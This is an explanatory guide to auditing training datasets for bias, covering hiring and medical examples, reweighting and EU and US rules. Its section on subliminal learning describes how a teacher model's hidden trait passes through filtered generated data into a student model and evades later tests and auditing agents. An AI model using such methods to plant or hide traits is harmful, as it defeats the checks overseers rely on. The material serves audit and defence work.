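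p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose a dataset has a 30% chance of containing a particular bias, and the audit wrongly flags 10% of datasets without it. A clean result lowers the chance of bias to 4.5% if the audit detects 90% of datasets with the bias, but only to 19% if it detects 50%. If it detects 10%, the chance stays at 30%, because the audit comes back clean equally often with and without the bias.

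For some biases, d is close to zero no matter how careful the auditor is, because the usual tests never use the data that would reveal them.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

Tests that compare attributes with the label rely on the label being right. The health program that predicted the cost of care instead of illness would pass many of them. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) write in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the program was "competently predicting the wrong thing". Citing the 2019 research, they report that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

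A variant of the invented skin-lesion dataset shows how this can happen. Suppose the records list a lesion as malignant only if a biopsy confirmed it. In each of two groups of patients, 20% of lesions are malignant, but doctors biopsy 90% of the malignant lesions in the first group and 50% in the second. The recorded rates are then 18% and 10%, which an auditor could mistake for a real difference in cancer rates. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would have a measured sensitivity of 100% in both groups, but it would miss 10% of the cancers in the first group and 50% in the second.

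Finding the problem requires measuring the target in a second way on a random sample that includes patients with a negative label. In this example, following up 200 lesions recorded as benign in each group would turn up about five cancers in the first group and 22 in the second. A similar comparison, of how sick Black and White patients with the same score were, revealed the fault in the health program. But the second measure can share the first one's bias. For example, a count of diagnosed illnesses also misses people who rarely see a doctor.

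Sometimes there is no second measure to check a label against. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, and why each proxy represents the underlying goal. Someone would then have to justify the label, though that wouldn't prove it is right.

### When an average hides the gap

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All had gone through pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants by how they play online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then classified each applicant as recommended or not recommended.

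US guidance defines adverse impact as a group having a selection rate less than 80% of the most-selected group's rate, where the difference is statistically significant. The researchers applied this test to all applications together and then separately to each position with enough applicants of known race.

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
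|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |

Every group passes when the applications are pooled. But 26% of applications from Black people went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, and 15% of applications from Asian people went to positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants. If both groups had matched the top group's recommendation rate in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have been recommended.

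In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains the effect using a model that favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs. If the model recommends 60% of the group and 40% of everyone else for the warehouse job, and the reverse for the finance job, the pooled rates can be equal even though each job has a ratio of 0.67. Grouping similar jobs didn't solve the problem in the real data. Of the named occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8.

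Testing hundreds of positions will produce some low ratios by chance, especially when each group is always compared with whichever group did best. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, which reduced the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest, because there were slightly fewer Hispanic applicants than Black applicants, yet under 1% of positions had adverse impact on Hispanic applicants. The study didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, so it doesn't show whether an employer could justify any of the gaps.

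Splitting the data too finely causes the opposite error. The researchers required at least 30 applicants of known race per position. Suppose a position has 30 Black applicants and 1,000 White applicants, and the model recommends 58% of the White applicants. The difference would be statistically significant only if the model recommended fewer than about 40% of the Black applicants. A position where the Black rate is 0.75 times the White rate, or 43.5%, would therefore pass.

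An auditor should split the results by the unit in which someone makes the decision, such as a job or a clinic, and report which units are too small to judge. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, but Fortune (2026) reports that the city's guidance appears to call for pooling data across positions and employers. The auditor should also split results by content, since a vision-language model's bias can differ between clusters of images.

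Even auditing every position separately would miss a pattern that spans them. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is more than chance would predict. One reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Finding such a pattern requires following the same people from one decision to the next. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) traces candidates through several stages of recruitment at one public employment agency instead of testing a single tool.

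### When the attribute is missing or guessed

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, so Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out positions with too few applicants whose race was known. They expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result.

Missing values can also distort the rates. If 60% of a group's applicants don't state their race and the model recommends 52.5% of the rest, the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 21% to 81%. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but the audit can't show that. Comparing the scores of people who did and didn't answer, and the jobs they applied for, would show any obvious differences between the two sets.

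Some auditors use software to guess missing race or gender labels from names or photographs. The software's mistakes mix the groups, which usually makes them look more alike. Suppose a hiring model recommends 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. Of the people the software labels Black, 80% are Black and 20% are White. Of those it labels White, 95% are White and 5% are Black. If the mistakes are unrelated to the recommendations, the auditor will measure rates of 59.25% for applicants labeled White and 48% for those labeled Black, and the ratio of 0.81 will pass the test.

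With two groups, the relationship is

measured gap = true gap × (share of first label correct + share of second label correct − 1)

The multiplier here is 0.75, so the true gap of 15 points appears as 11.25. An auditor who knows how often each label is correct can divide the measured gap by the multiplier to recover the true one. To learn this, the auditor needs a sample of people from the same dataset who have stated their own race, since the software may make different mistakes on other data.

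The correction fails if the software's mistakes depend on the hiring model's recommendation. If the software recognized Black applicants less often when the model recommended them, the audit would exaggerate the gap. The auditor should therefore check the software's accuracy separately for people the model recommended and people it didn't.

### When the source data are unpublished

Many developers don't publish the data behind a pretrained model. An outsider can still infer something about a language model's training data mixture from the text it generates, because distinctive patterns in web text survive training.

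Mansour and Heckel tested this on two models with 1.3 billion parameters and known training mixtures. One was trained on books, computer code, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The other was also trained on C4, scientific preprints and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They gave each model one random word or word fragment, let it continue, and repeated this until they had 2,048 texts. They then used a classifier trained on the original sources to assign each text to one of them.

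For most sources, the share of texts that the classifier assigned to them was close to their true share of the training data. Its main error was assigning some Common Crawl text to C4, which is a subset of Common Crawl. On the four-source model, the seven-source classifier assigned almost nothing to preprints or Stack Exchange, but it again assigned some text to C4.

A classifier's accuracy depends on how different the sources are. One classifier was 98.25% accurate on original text from six sources, including code and Wikipedia, and 89.15% accurate on text generated by models trained on three web datasets.

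An auditor can correct for a classifier's known error rates. Suppose the classifier labels 95% of texts from source A correctly, mislabels 10% of texts from source B as A, and assigns 61% of a model's output to A. The estimated share of A is then (0.61 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 60%. This correction assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on generated text as on original text.

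The method can't find a source that the auditor left off the classifier's list, because the classifier has to assign every text to a listed source. It is also poor at finding small sources, since one that supplied 1% of the data may be indistinguishable from the errors of a classifier that mislabels 2% of texts. And an auditor can't tell from a source's share of the data how that source is biased, such as which dialects a filter removed from it.

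Models trained as assistants are harder to examine because they answer a random word with an offer of help. Mansour and Heckel compared such models by their answers to the same prompts. For one popular set of prompts, a small classifier trying to tell DeepSeek-V3 from GPT-4o was wrong 48.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A much larger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data may have included GPT-4o's answers. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned another model on GPT-4o's answers, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This makes their explanation plausible, but two models could resemble each other for other reasons.

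### When no single example shows the bias

Text generated by a model can carry a bias that nobody could find by reading it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student share a base model.

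Blank and colleagues found that the instruction works much like adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal representation. The student learns a very similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the data, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Each example pushes the student only slightly in the vector's direction, but the push is consistent over thousands of examples. A different base model represents concepts differently, so the same examples don't push it toward owls.

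The problem extends beyond numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight more kinds of task, though it varied a lot. With summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

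It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that training five open models on number data raised the probability of naming the target animal by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 0.03 points after training on neutral data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues also saw it only with methods like LoRA. However, LoRA is very common, and Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is undisclosed.

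A test of the finished student can easily miss the trait. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favorite animals when tested with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, and in 13% when tested without a system prompt. The rate before fine-tuning was 9%. Yanagisawa and colleagues observed that a trait can rise and then fall during training, so a team that tests only the last version may miss a bias in an earlier version it also uses.

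If a dataset contains generated text, the auditor should find out which model produced it and whether the new model has the same base model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests testing the generating model directly for unwanted traits. This is probably easier than searching that model's output, but it requires a record of where the text came from.

### Scoring training data against trait directions

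Auditors can partly check the data itself with persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal representations that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. An auditor can estimate it by averaging the representations of responses that show the trait and subtracting the average for responses that don't.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for scoring a training example, called the projection difference:

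score = v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

Here v is the trait's direction, x is the prompt, y is the dataset's answer and y′ is the model's own answer before training. The function a gives the model's representation of a prompt and answer, and the dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. If the dataset's answer lies 3 units along the "flattery" direction and the model's own answer lies 1 unit along it, the score is 2. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training on an answer the model would have given anyway changes the model very little.

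Averaging the scores could in principle reveal a bias too weak to see in any one example. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the bias adds 0.05 to each. With 10,000 examples, the standard error of the average is 0.01, so the shift is five standard errors. The auditor would need comparable neutral data to know what average to expect. Kowal and colleagues didn't test the score on subliminal data, so this use is speculative.

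One experiment compared the projection difference with three other methods on four datasets, in which half the examples were ordinary and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or mistakes in math. The examples were ranked by each method, the highest-ranked ones were removed, and a model was fine-tuned on the rest and measured for how "evil" or sycophantic it became. The projection difference worked well on medical advice and opinions, which are close to the behavior being measured. There it outperformed influence functions, a much slower method that estimates how a model would change if one example counted for more. On the math mistakes it was less reliable than influence functions, and a simpler version that skips the subtraction sometimes failed completely.

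Concept Influence, which combines a trait direction with influence functions, was the most accurate method. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection difference. An auditor could use the faster method for a first pass, but a low score is weak evidence of safety when the training topic is far from the trait of concern, such as arithmetic data checked for malice. The experiments also don't establish a score below which a whole dataset is safe, because the researchers ranked examples within datasets they already knew were half bad.

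The score covers only traits that the auditor has named and has a direction for. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure couldn't extract directions for some traits, although the researchers could borrow one from a related fine-tuned model. A missing direction therefore doesn't mean that a model lacks the trait.

A small trial of the fine-tuning gives more direct evidence. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured how often the trait appeared on that subject and on others. The rates followed an approximately straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve:

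probit(rate on another subject) = α + β × probit(rate on the training subject)

For example, if α were −1 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe advice on 84% of medical questions would give it on about 31% of questions in the other subject. When the researchers fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

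A trial on one subject can help predict a model's behavior on another, but less reliably for unsafe advice. For one pair of subjects, the slope β was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. A team also needs results from several earlier models to fit the line for each pair.

### How often audit tools catch planted biases

The best way to estimate d and f is to plant known biases in some datasets, leave others clean, and count how many of each a tool flags. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) did this for a screen that runs before training. The screen checks whether a model assigns a dataset's examples a higher probability when the prompt states the suspected bias. It flagged 15 of 24 datasets with planted biases and none of 12 neutral ones.

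If the auditor initially put the chance that a dataset was biased at 30%, a clean result at those rates would lower it to about 14%. The real chance may be higher, because the auditor has to guess which bias to test for and the screen tended to miss weaker biases. Twelve neutral datasets are also too few to rule out false alarms, since a tool with a 22% false-alarm rate would still pass all 12 about one time in 20.

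*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested an auditing tool on student models after training, without specifying which trait to detect. For traits that amount to a preference for a single word, the tool separated affected students from clean ones with an AUC of 0.999 and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. It failed for behavior carried in the body of the network. This is a serious gap because most biases that worry auditors aren't a preference for one word.

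AI agents can also run audits. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), subliminal datasets were the hardest kind of attack for these agents to detect. The agents also gave a high risk score to a dataset about proteins, which they took for false medical information. *BIASINSPECTOR* (2025) describes the evaluation of agents that look for bias in tables as underexplored and proposes a benchmark built on five public datasets.

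*Domino* (2022) notes that most public datasets don't identify the groups on which a model fails, so earlier evaluations of slice discovery were qualitative, artificial or small. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) proposes measuring both the share of true problem groups that a method finds and the share of its reported groups that are false. Measuring the second share requires a complete list of the model's true problem groups. Planting a bias doesn't supply one, because the model may have other weaknesses.

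None of these adequately compares audit tools head to head. They use different data, biases and definitions of success, so the 15 of 24 datasets here cannot be soundly compared with the 32 of 36 artificial attributes that Pavlak and colleagues' detectability test flagged. False alarms deserve as much attention as detections, since three of the 12 shortcut detectors that Cajas and colleagues tested raised an alarm every time.

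An auditor can get more relevant figures by running a blind test on the dataset being audited. A colleague makes several dozen copies or samples, adds an artificial marker linked to the label in half of them, and varies the strength of the link. The auditor then runs the full procedure without knowing which copies have the marker. Even if the auditor finds all of 30 planted biases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. The result also applies only to biases like the planted ones, so an auditor who finds every marker may still miss a label that measures the wrong thing.

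## Deciding what to do with a dataset that fails

A team whose dataset fails an audit has seven main options. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Option | Bias it can address | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drop or mask the attribute | A shortcut in one column or one part of the image | Other features act as proxies |
| Reweight the examples | A spurious correlation, or a group's small share | A few examples count too much, or a real difference disappears |
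| Resample the examples | The same as reweighting | The team throws away data or repeats it |
| Collect more data | Under-representation and missing combinations | The new data have the old flaw |
| Change the source | A bias in pretrained weights or a feature list | The new source has a similar bias |
| Restrict the model's use | Groups or conditions that the data don't cover | Users ignore the limit, or the people left out get nothing |
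| Abandon the dataset | Labels that measure the wrong thing | Models and feature lists made from it stay in use |

The first three options leave the labels as they are. If the labels are wrong, the team has to collect new ones.

### Dropping or masking the attribute

A team can delete a column from a table, or crop out a ruler or cover a hospital's marking in an image. Ferrara calls relying on such removal alone "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it because proxies remain. In the invented skin-lesion dataset, these include the lighting and camera.

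After masking, the auditor should repeat the detectability test. If a classifier can still recover the clinic, the team needs another remedy. The team should also keep the dropped attribute in a separate file, because without it nobody can check the model for differences between clinics.

### Reweighting the two clinics

Reweighting multiplies each example's contribution to the training loss by a weight. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, study a widely used formula by Kamiran and Calders, which *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) also applies to patients in treatment for opioid addiction. For the invented dataset, it is

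weight = P(clinic) × P(diagnosis) / P(clinic, diagnosis)

The top line is the share of images that each combination of clinic and diagnosis would have if the two were unrelated. The bottom line is the share it actually has.

| | Images | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, clinic A | 800 | 16% | 8% | 2.00 | 1,600 |
| Benign, clinic A | 7,200 | 64% | 72% | 0.89 | 6,400 |
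| Malignant, clinic B | 1,200 | 4% | 12% | 0.33 | 400 |
| Benign, clinic B | 800 | 16% | 8% | 2.00 | 1,600 |

In the weighted data, 20% of lesions at each clinic are malignant, so the mutual information between clinic and diagnosis falls from 0.15 bits to zero. The rule that labels every image from clinic B malignant now finds 400 of 2,000 weighted cancers, or 20%, the same share as in the population.

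Unequal weights make estimates noisier. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the malignant images, this is 2,000² / 3,333, or 1,200, so the team's 2,000 images give the precision of 1,200. That loss is acceptable for removing the shortcut, but it would be much larger with smaller cells. If only 20 of clinic B's 2,000 images were benign, each benign image would have a weight of about 72, and a single cancer mislabeled as benign would count as much as about 72 ordinary images.

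If clinic B had supplied no benign images, the formula would divide by zero. Weighting can't fix this, because the dataset has no examples of how a benign lesion looks through clinic B's camera. The same is true for a skin tone or an age group that nobody photographed.

The example weights can also lose their effect if a large network trains until it fits every example almost perfectly, because there is then little error left to multiply.

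### When the difference between groups is real

The weights suit the invented dataset because cancer is equally common among the two clinics' patients. Ionescu and colleagues tested the weights on groups that differ in how common the event is. They simulated 3,000 accurately labeled datasets of 10,000 people for each of six conditions, and trained models with and without the weights. In one condition, 20% of the people belonged to a minority, and 13.5% of that minority had the event, compared with 10% of everyone else.

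With logistic regression, reweighting raised the share of minority cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. The gap in miss rates between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of that narrowing came from the increase in the minority's miss rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a team that checked only accuracy and the gap would have thought the repair had worked. The minority's miss rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points across six kinds of classifier.

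The explanation is simple for a logistic regression that includes group membership. In large samples, if the model is correctly specified, the weights shift each group's predicted log-odds by

logit(overall rate) − logit(group's rate)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A large group pulls the overall rate toward its own, so the small group gets the bigger shift. Suppose clinic B were a referral center where 60% of lesions really were malignant. Its shift would be logit(0.2) − logit(0.6), or −1.79. A lesion with a correct estimate of 80% would drop to 40%, and a model that reports cancer above 50% would miss it.

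Reweighting can help when the recorded difference is false. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. If women from ethnic minorities are less likely to get screened, the records undercount their cases. Weights that raise their predicted risk may partly correct this, but without showing which women have unrecorded cases.

Reweighting can also suit a team that has decided not to reproduce a real gap between groups. In the census income data, each high-earning woman would get a weight of 2.20 and each high-earning man 0.79. Whatever its reason for reweighting, the team needs an outside estimate of each group's true rate before it chooses weights, and should compare the model's errors for each group before and after reweighting.

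### Weights that match the target population

A team can instead choose weights that make the dataset resemble the people the model will serve. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, use

weight = P(selected) / P(selected | features, group)

By Bayes' rule, this weight equals an example's frequency in the population divided by its frequency in the dataset. If patients over 70 supplied 15% of the images but make up 25% of the deployment logs, each of their images gets a weight of 0.25/0.15, or 1.67, and every other image gets 0.88.

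Du and Wu use unlabeled target data to estimate the selection probabilities, by counting how often each combination of features occurs in the two datasets. This works for tables with few categories, but two photographs are almost never identical, so for images a team could use dataset classification instead. A classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from each dataset to predict which one an image came from. If it gives an image a probability p of coming from the target, the image's weight is p/(1 − p), so an image with p = 0.75 has a weight of 3.

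Because estimated selection probabilities contain errors, Du and Wu assume the true probabilities lie within a margin of the estimates and train the model for the worst case in that range. They also limit the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. This limit can do harm when the groups' true rates differ.

Their method assumes that selection doesn't depend on the label once the features and group are known. The invented dataset violates this, and weights based on the clinic alone would all be 1.

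A small labeled sample from the target can correct this, but only roughly. In a sample of 250 patients, about 50 would come from clinic B, and the 95% interval for their malignancy rate would run from about 9% to 31%. The weight for malignant images from clinic B could then be anything from 0.15 to 0.52.

Without any target data, the team has to guess how likely each example was to be selected. Du and Wu sort the training examples into clusters and assume that all examples in a cluster had the same chance of selection and that no cluster's chance was too far from the average. They then train for the worst case within that range. They report good accuracy and fairness on two real datasets, but the team can't tell from the training data whether the assumptions hold elsewhere. Both versions require every kind of example to have had some chance of selection, so neither can make up for a missing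 group.

### Resampling

Resampling changes how often an example appears instead of how much it counts. A team that discarded images to match the weighted table above could keep only 5,000 of the 10,000 and would lose 1,000 of clinic B's 1,200 malignant lesions. Repeating images from the small cells avoids this loss, but a model may memorize the copies. The team should split off the test data before copying anything, or the same image could end up in both the training and test sets.

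The choice of groups matters more than the method. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes resampling that gives every chosen group equal weight and keeps the mix inside each group the same. If a team used it to give the two clinics equal shares of the invented dataset, the clinics' malignancy rates would still be 10% and 60%, and the clinic's mutual information with the diagnosis would rise from 0.15 to 0.21 bits. Balancing malignant and benign images while ignoring the clinic would also raise it to 0.21 bits. Only resampling by clinic and diagnosis together removes the shortcut.

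### Does balancing the data help?

Rebalancing a dataset's subgroups sometimes has no effect. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. They used handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions from HAM10000 and online comments.

On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was about the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. On skin lesions, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source collection if it had not been trained on any from that collection. Groups that were scarce in the original training data, or on which the model did badly, did not reliably gain from a larger share of the fine-tuning data.

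What did predict the gain was how differently the model represented the two groups. Alloula and colleagues measured this with total variation distance among examples with the same label. If the distance is at most ε and only the last layer changes, they prove that

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

when two training sets differ only in the groups' shares. With ε at 0.02 and a 1-point change overall, no group's accuracy could change by more than 5 points. In practice the bound is often too loose to use. Even random groups of digits had a measured distance of roughly 0.08, because small samples inflate the estimate, and that alone would allow a change of 16 points.

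In two large radiology models, the distance correlated strongly (0.60 to 0.95) with the benefit of a larger share of the data. Balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or view raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. A team with a limited budget could therefore measure the distances first, then collect data for the attributes with the largest distances. In the invented dataset, the clinic would be a more likely candidate than age or sex.

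The result applies only to each group's share of the dataset. Alloula and colleagues didn't test whether balancing removes a spurious correlation that a model could use as a shortcut, and they warn against using their findings as an excuse to stop collecting data on marginalized groups.

Other results in this field are just as mixed. Race-balanced pretraining and pronoun balancing did little to reduce bias, but raising the share of women among examples with bags under their eyes did reduce it. Balancing seems most likely to help when the team knows which combination of attribute and label causes the problem and changes it. A trial on a small model is worth running before paying for a large balanced dataset.

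### Collecting, replacing, restricting and abandoning

New data are the only real remedy for an empty or nearly empty cell. To reach 20% malignancy at each clinic without discarding images, the team in the invented example would need about 1,000 more malignant images from clinic A and 4,000 more benign ones from clinic B. Clinic B would then supply 40% of the images instead of 20%, which the team could correct by weighting clinic B's images by 0.5 and clinic A's by 1.33.

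Photographing every patient who comes to clinic B over some period is safer than getting the benign images from a third clinic, because the third clinic's camera would become a sign of a harmless lesion. More images chosen or labeled the old way would repeat the old skew.

Replacing a pretrained model makes sense when the model is biased and the team can't retrain it. The replacement needs its own audit, since models trained on similar web data may have similar biases. Curating the fine-tuning data can take less work, if fine-tuning can update all the model's layers.

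Restricting the model to clinic A would remove the clinic as a shortcut if the team also trained it only on clinic A's images, but it would deny the service to a fifth of the patients. A written warning is a weak restriction. Software that rejects images from unapproved cameras is stronger, though it can't detect every condition missing from the data.

A team should abandon a dataset for a task when its label measures the wrong thing and nobody can get a better one, or when an attribute is perfectly correlated with the label and nobody can collect examples of the missing combinations. The dataset may still be fine for another task. If other teams have already used it, they need to know why it failed, since the weights and feature lists they derived from it will outlast the original files.

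### Setting pass and fail criteria first

The auditor and the team should write down the tests, the thresholds and the action that follows each failure before the audit. They should base each threshold on the harm that errors would cause. If they later change a threshold, they should record the old value and the reason.

A fixed threshold isn't enough, because small groups produce large differences by chance. Ferrara proposes using statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and reporting the smallest difference they could detect with the available data. Suppose a model finds about 80% of cancers, and each of two groups has 40 malignant test images. The true gap between the groups would have to be about 25 percentage points for a standard test to detect it four times in five, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the model works equally well for both.

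An audit therefore needs a third verdict for cases where the data can't decide. These are possible criteria for the invented dataset:

| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each clinic's share of images is within 5 points of the population's | No difference | Pass |
| Each clinic's malignancy rate is within 5 points of the population's | 10 points too low at A, 40 too high at B | Fail |
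| Each listed group has at least 246 malignant test images | 8 in the smallest group | Undecided |

The repaired dataset needs a different test from the one it failed. After reweighting, the malignancy rates match exactly because the team calculated the weights to make them match. The team would get better evidence by training a model with the weights and testing it at each clinic separately or on new patients.

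### What to record

The audit report should cover at least:

- where the data came from, who collected and labeled them, and what each filter removed
- the reference population and why the team chose it
- every test, including the ones the dataset passed, with thresholds and sample sizes
- attributes that nobody tested, and whether this was for lack of data, money or permission
- any repair, including the weights, and the uses that the audit does not support

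People most often leave out the list of untested attributes. Without it, a later team may assume that someone checked skin color when the dataset never recorded it.

Two formats can hold much of this information. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a set of written answers to questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses and upkeep. Croissant, which the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset's files and fields in a form that software can read, and has an extension for details such as known biases. It makes it easy to search many datasets or check that a documentation field contains an entry. A person still has to judge whether the entry is true, and a datasheet has more room for explanation.

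### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 10* page has the current text. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, must examine training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data.

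The data must also be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose and reflect the setting where the system will work. A camera shortcut in a cancer detector could fall under these rules because it could harm patients' health, even though it doesn't concern a social group. Article 10 also covers data origin, preparation and assumptions about what the data measure, so much of the record above would help a provider comply. The article sets no numerical thresholds.

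In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 10, for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 10, for AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
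| Article 4a, permission to use sensitive data to look for bias | Already in force |

A system already on the market before its compliance date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The Commission may relax parts of Article 10 for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify these cases, so developers of medical AI can't yet be sure of their exact duties.

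Article 4a replaces the old Article 10(5). It lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Other developers, and organizations that use AI systems, may do the same for biases likely to cause serious harm of the kinds described in Article 10, but Article 4a doesn't require them to look for these biases.

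The team may use the records only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, are inadequate for the job. It has to limit reuse, secure the records, control who sees them, and document why it needed them. It can't give other parties access, which seems to rule out simply sending the records to an outside auditor. It must delete the records once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Before then, an auditor should save the counts and error rates for each group, in a form that identifies nobody, so that a later audit can compare its results with them.

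Article 25 matters for transfer learning because it requires a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Article 25 applies from the same dates as Article 10. Until then, a team adapting someone else's model can ask for the source audit as a condition of buying it.

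### US guidance on medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA encourages developers to address bias early, test devices on representative populations, and monitor performance after release for problems such as drift, a gradual change in the data or the model's accuracy.

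Even final FDA guidance doesn't bind companies the way Article 10 will, but a developer who ignores it may have a harder time getting a device to market. In August, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, asking for views on how to assess risk, evaluate devices before sale and monitor them afterward.
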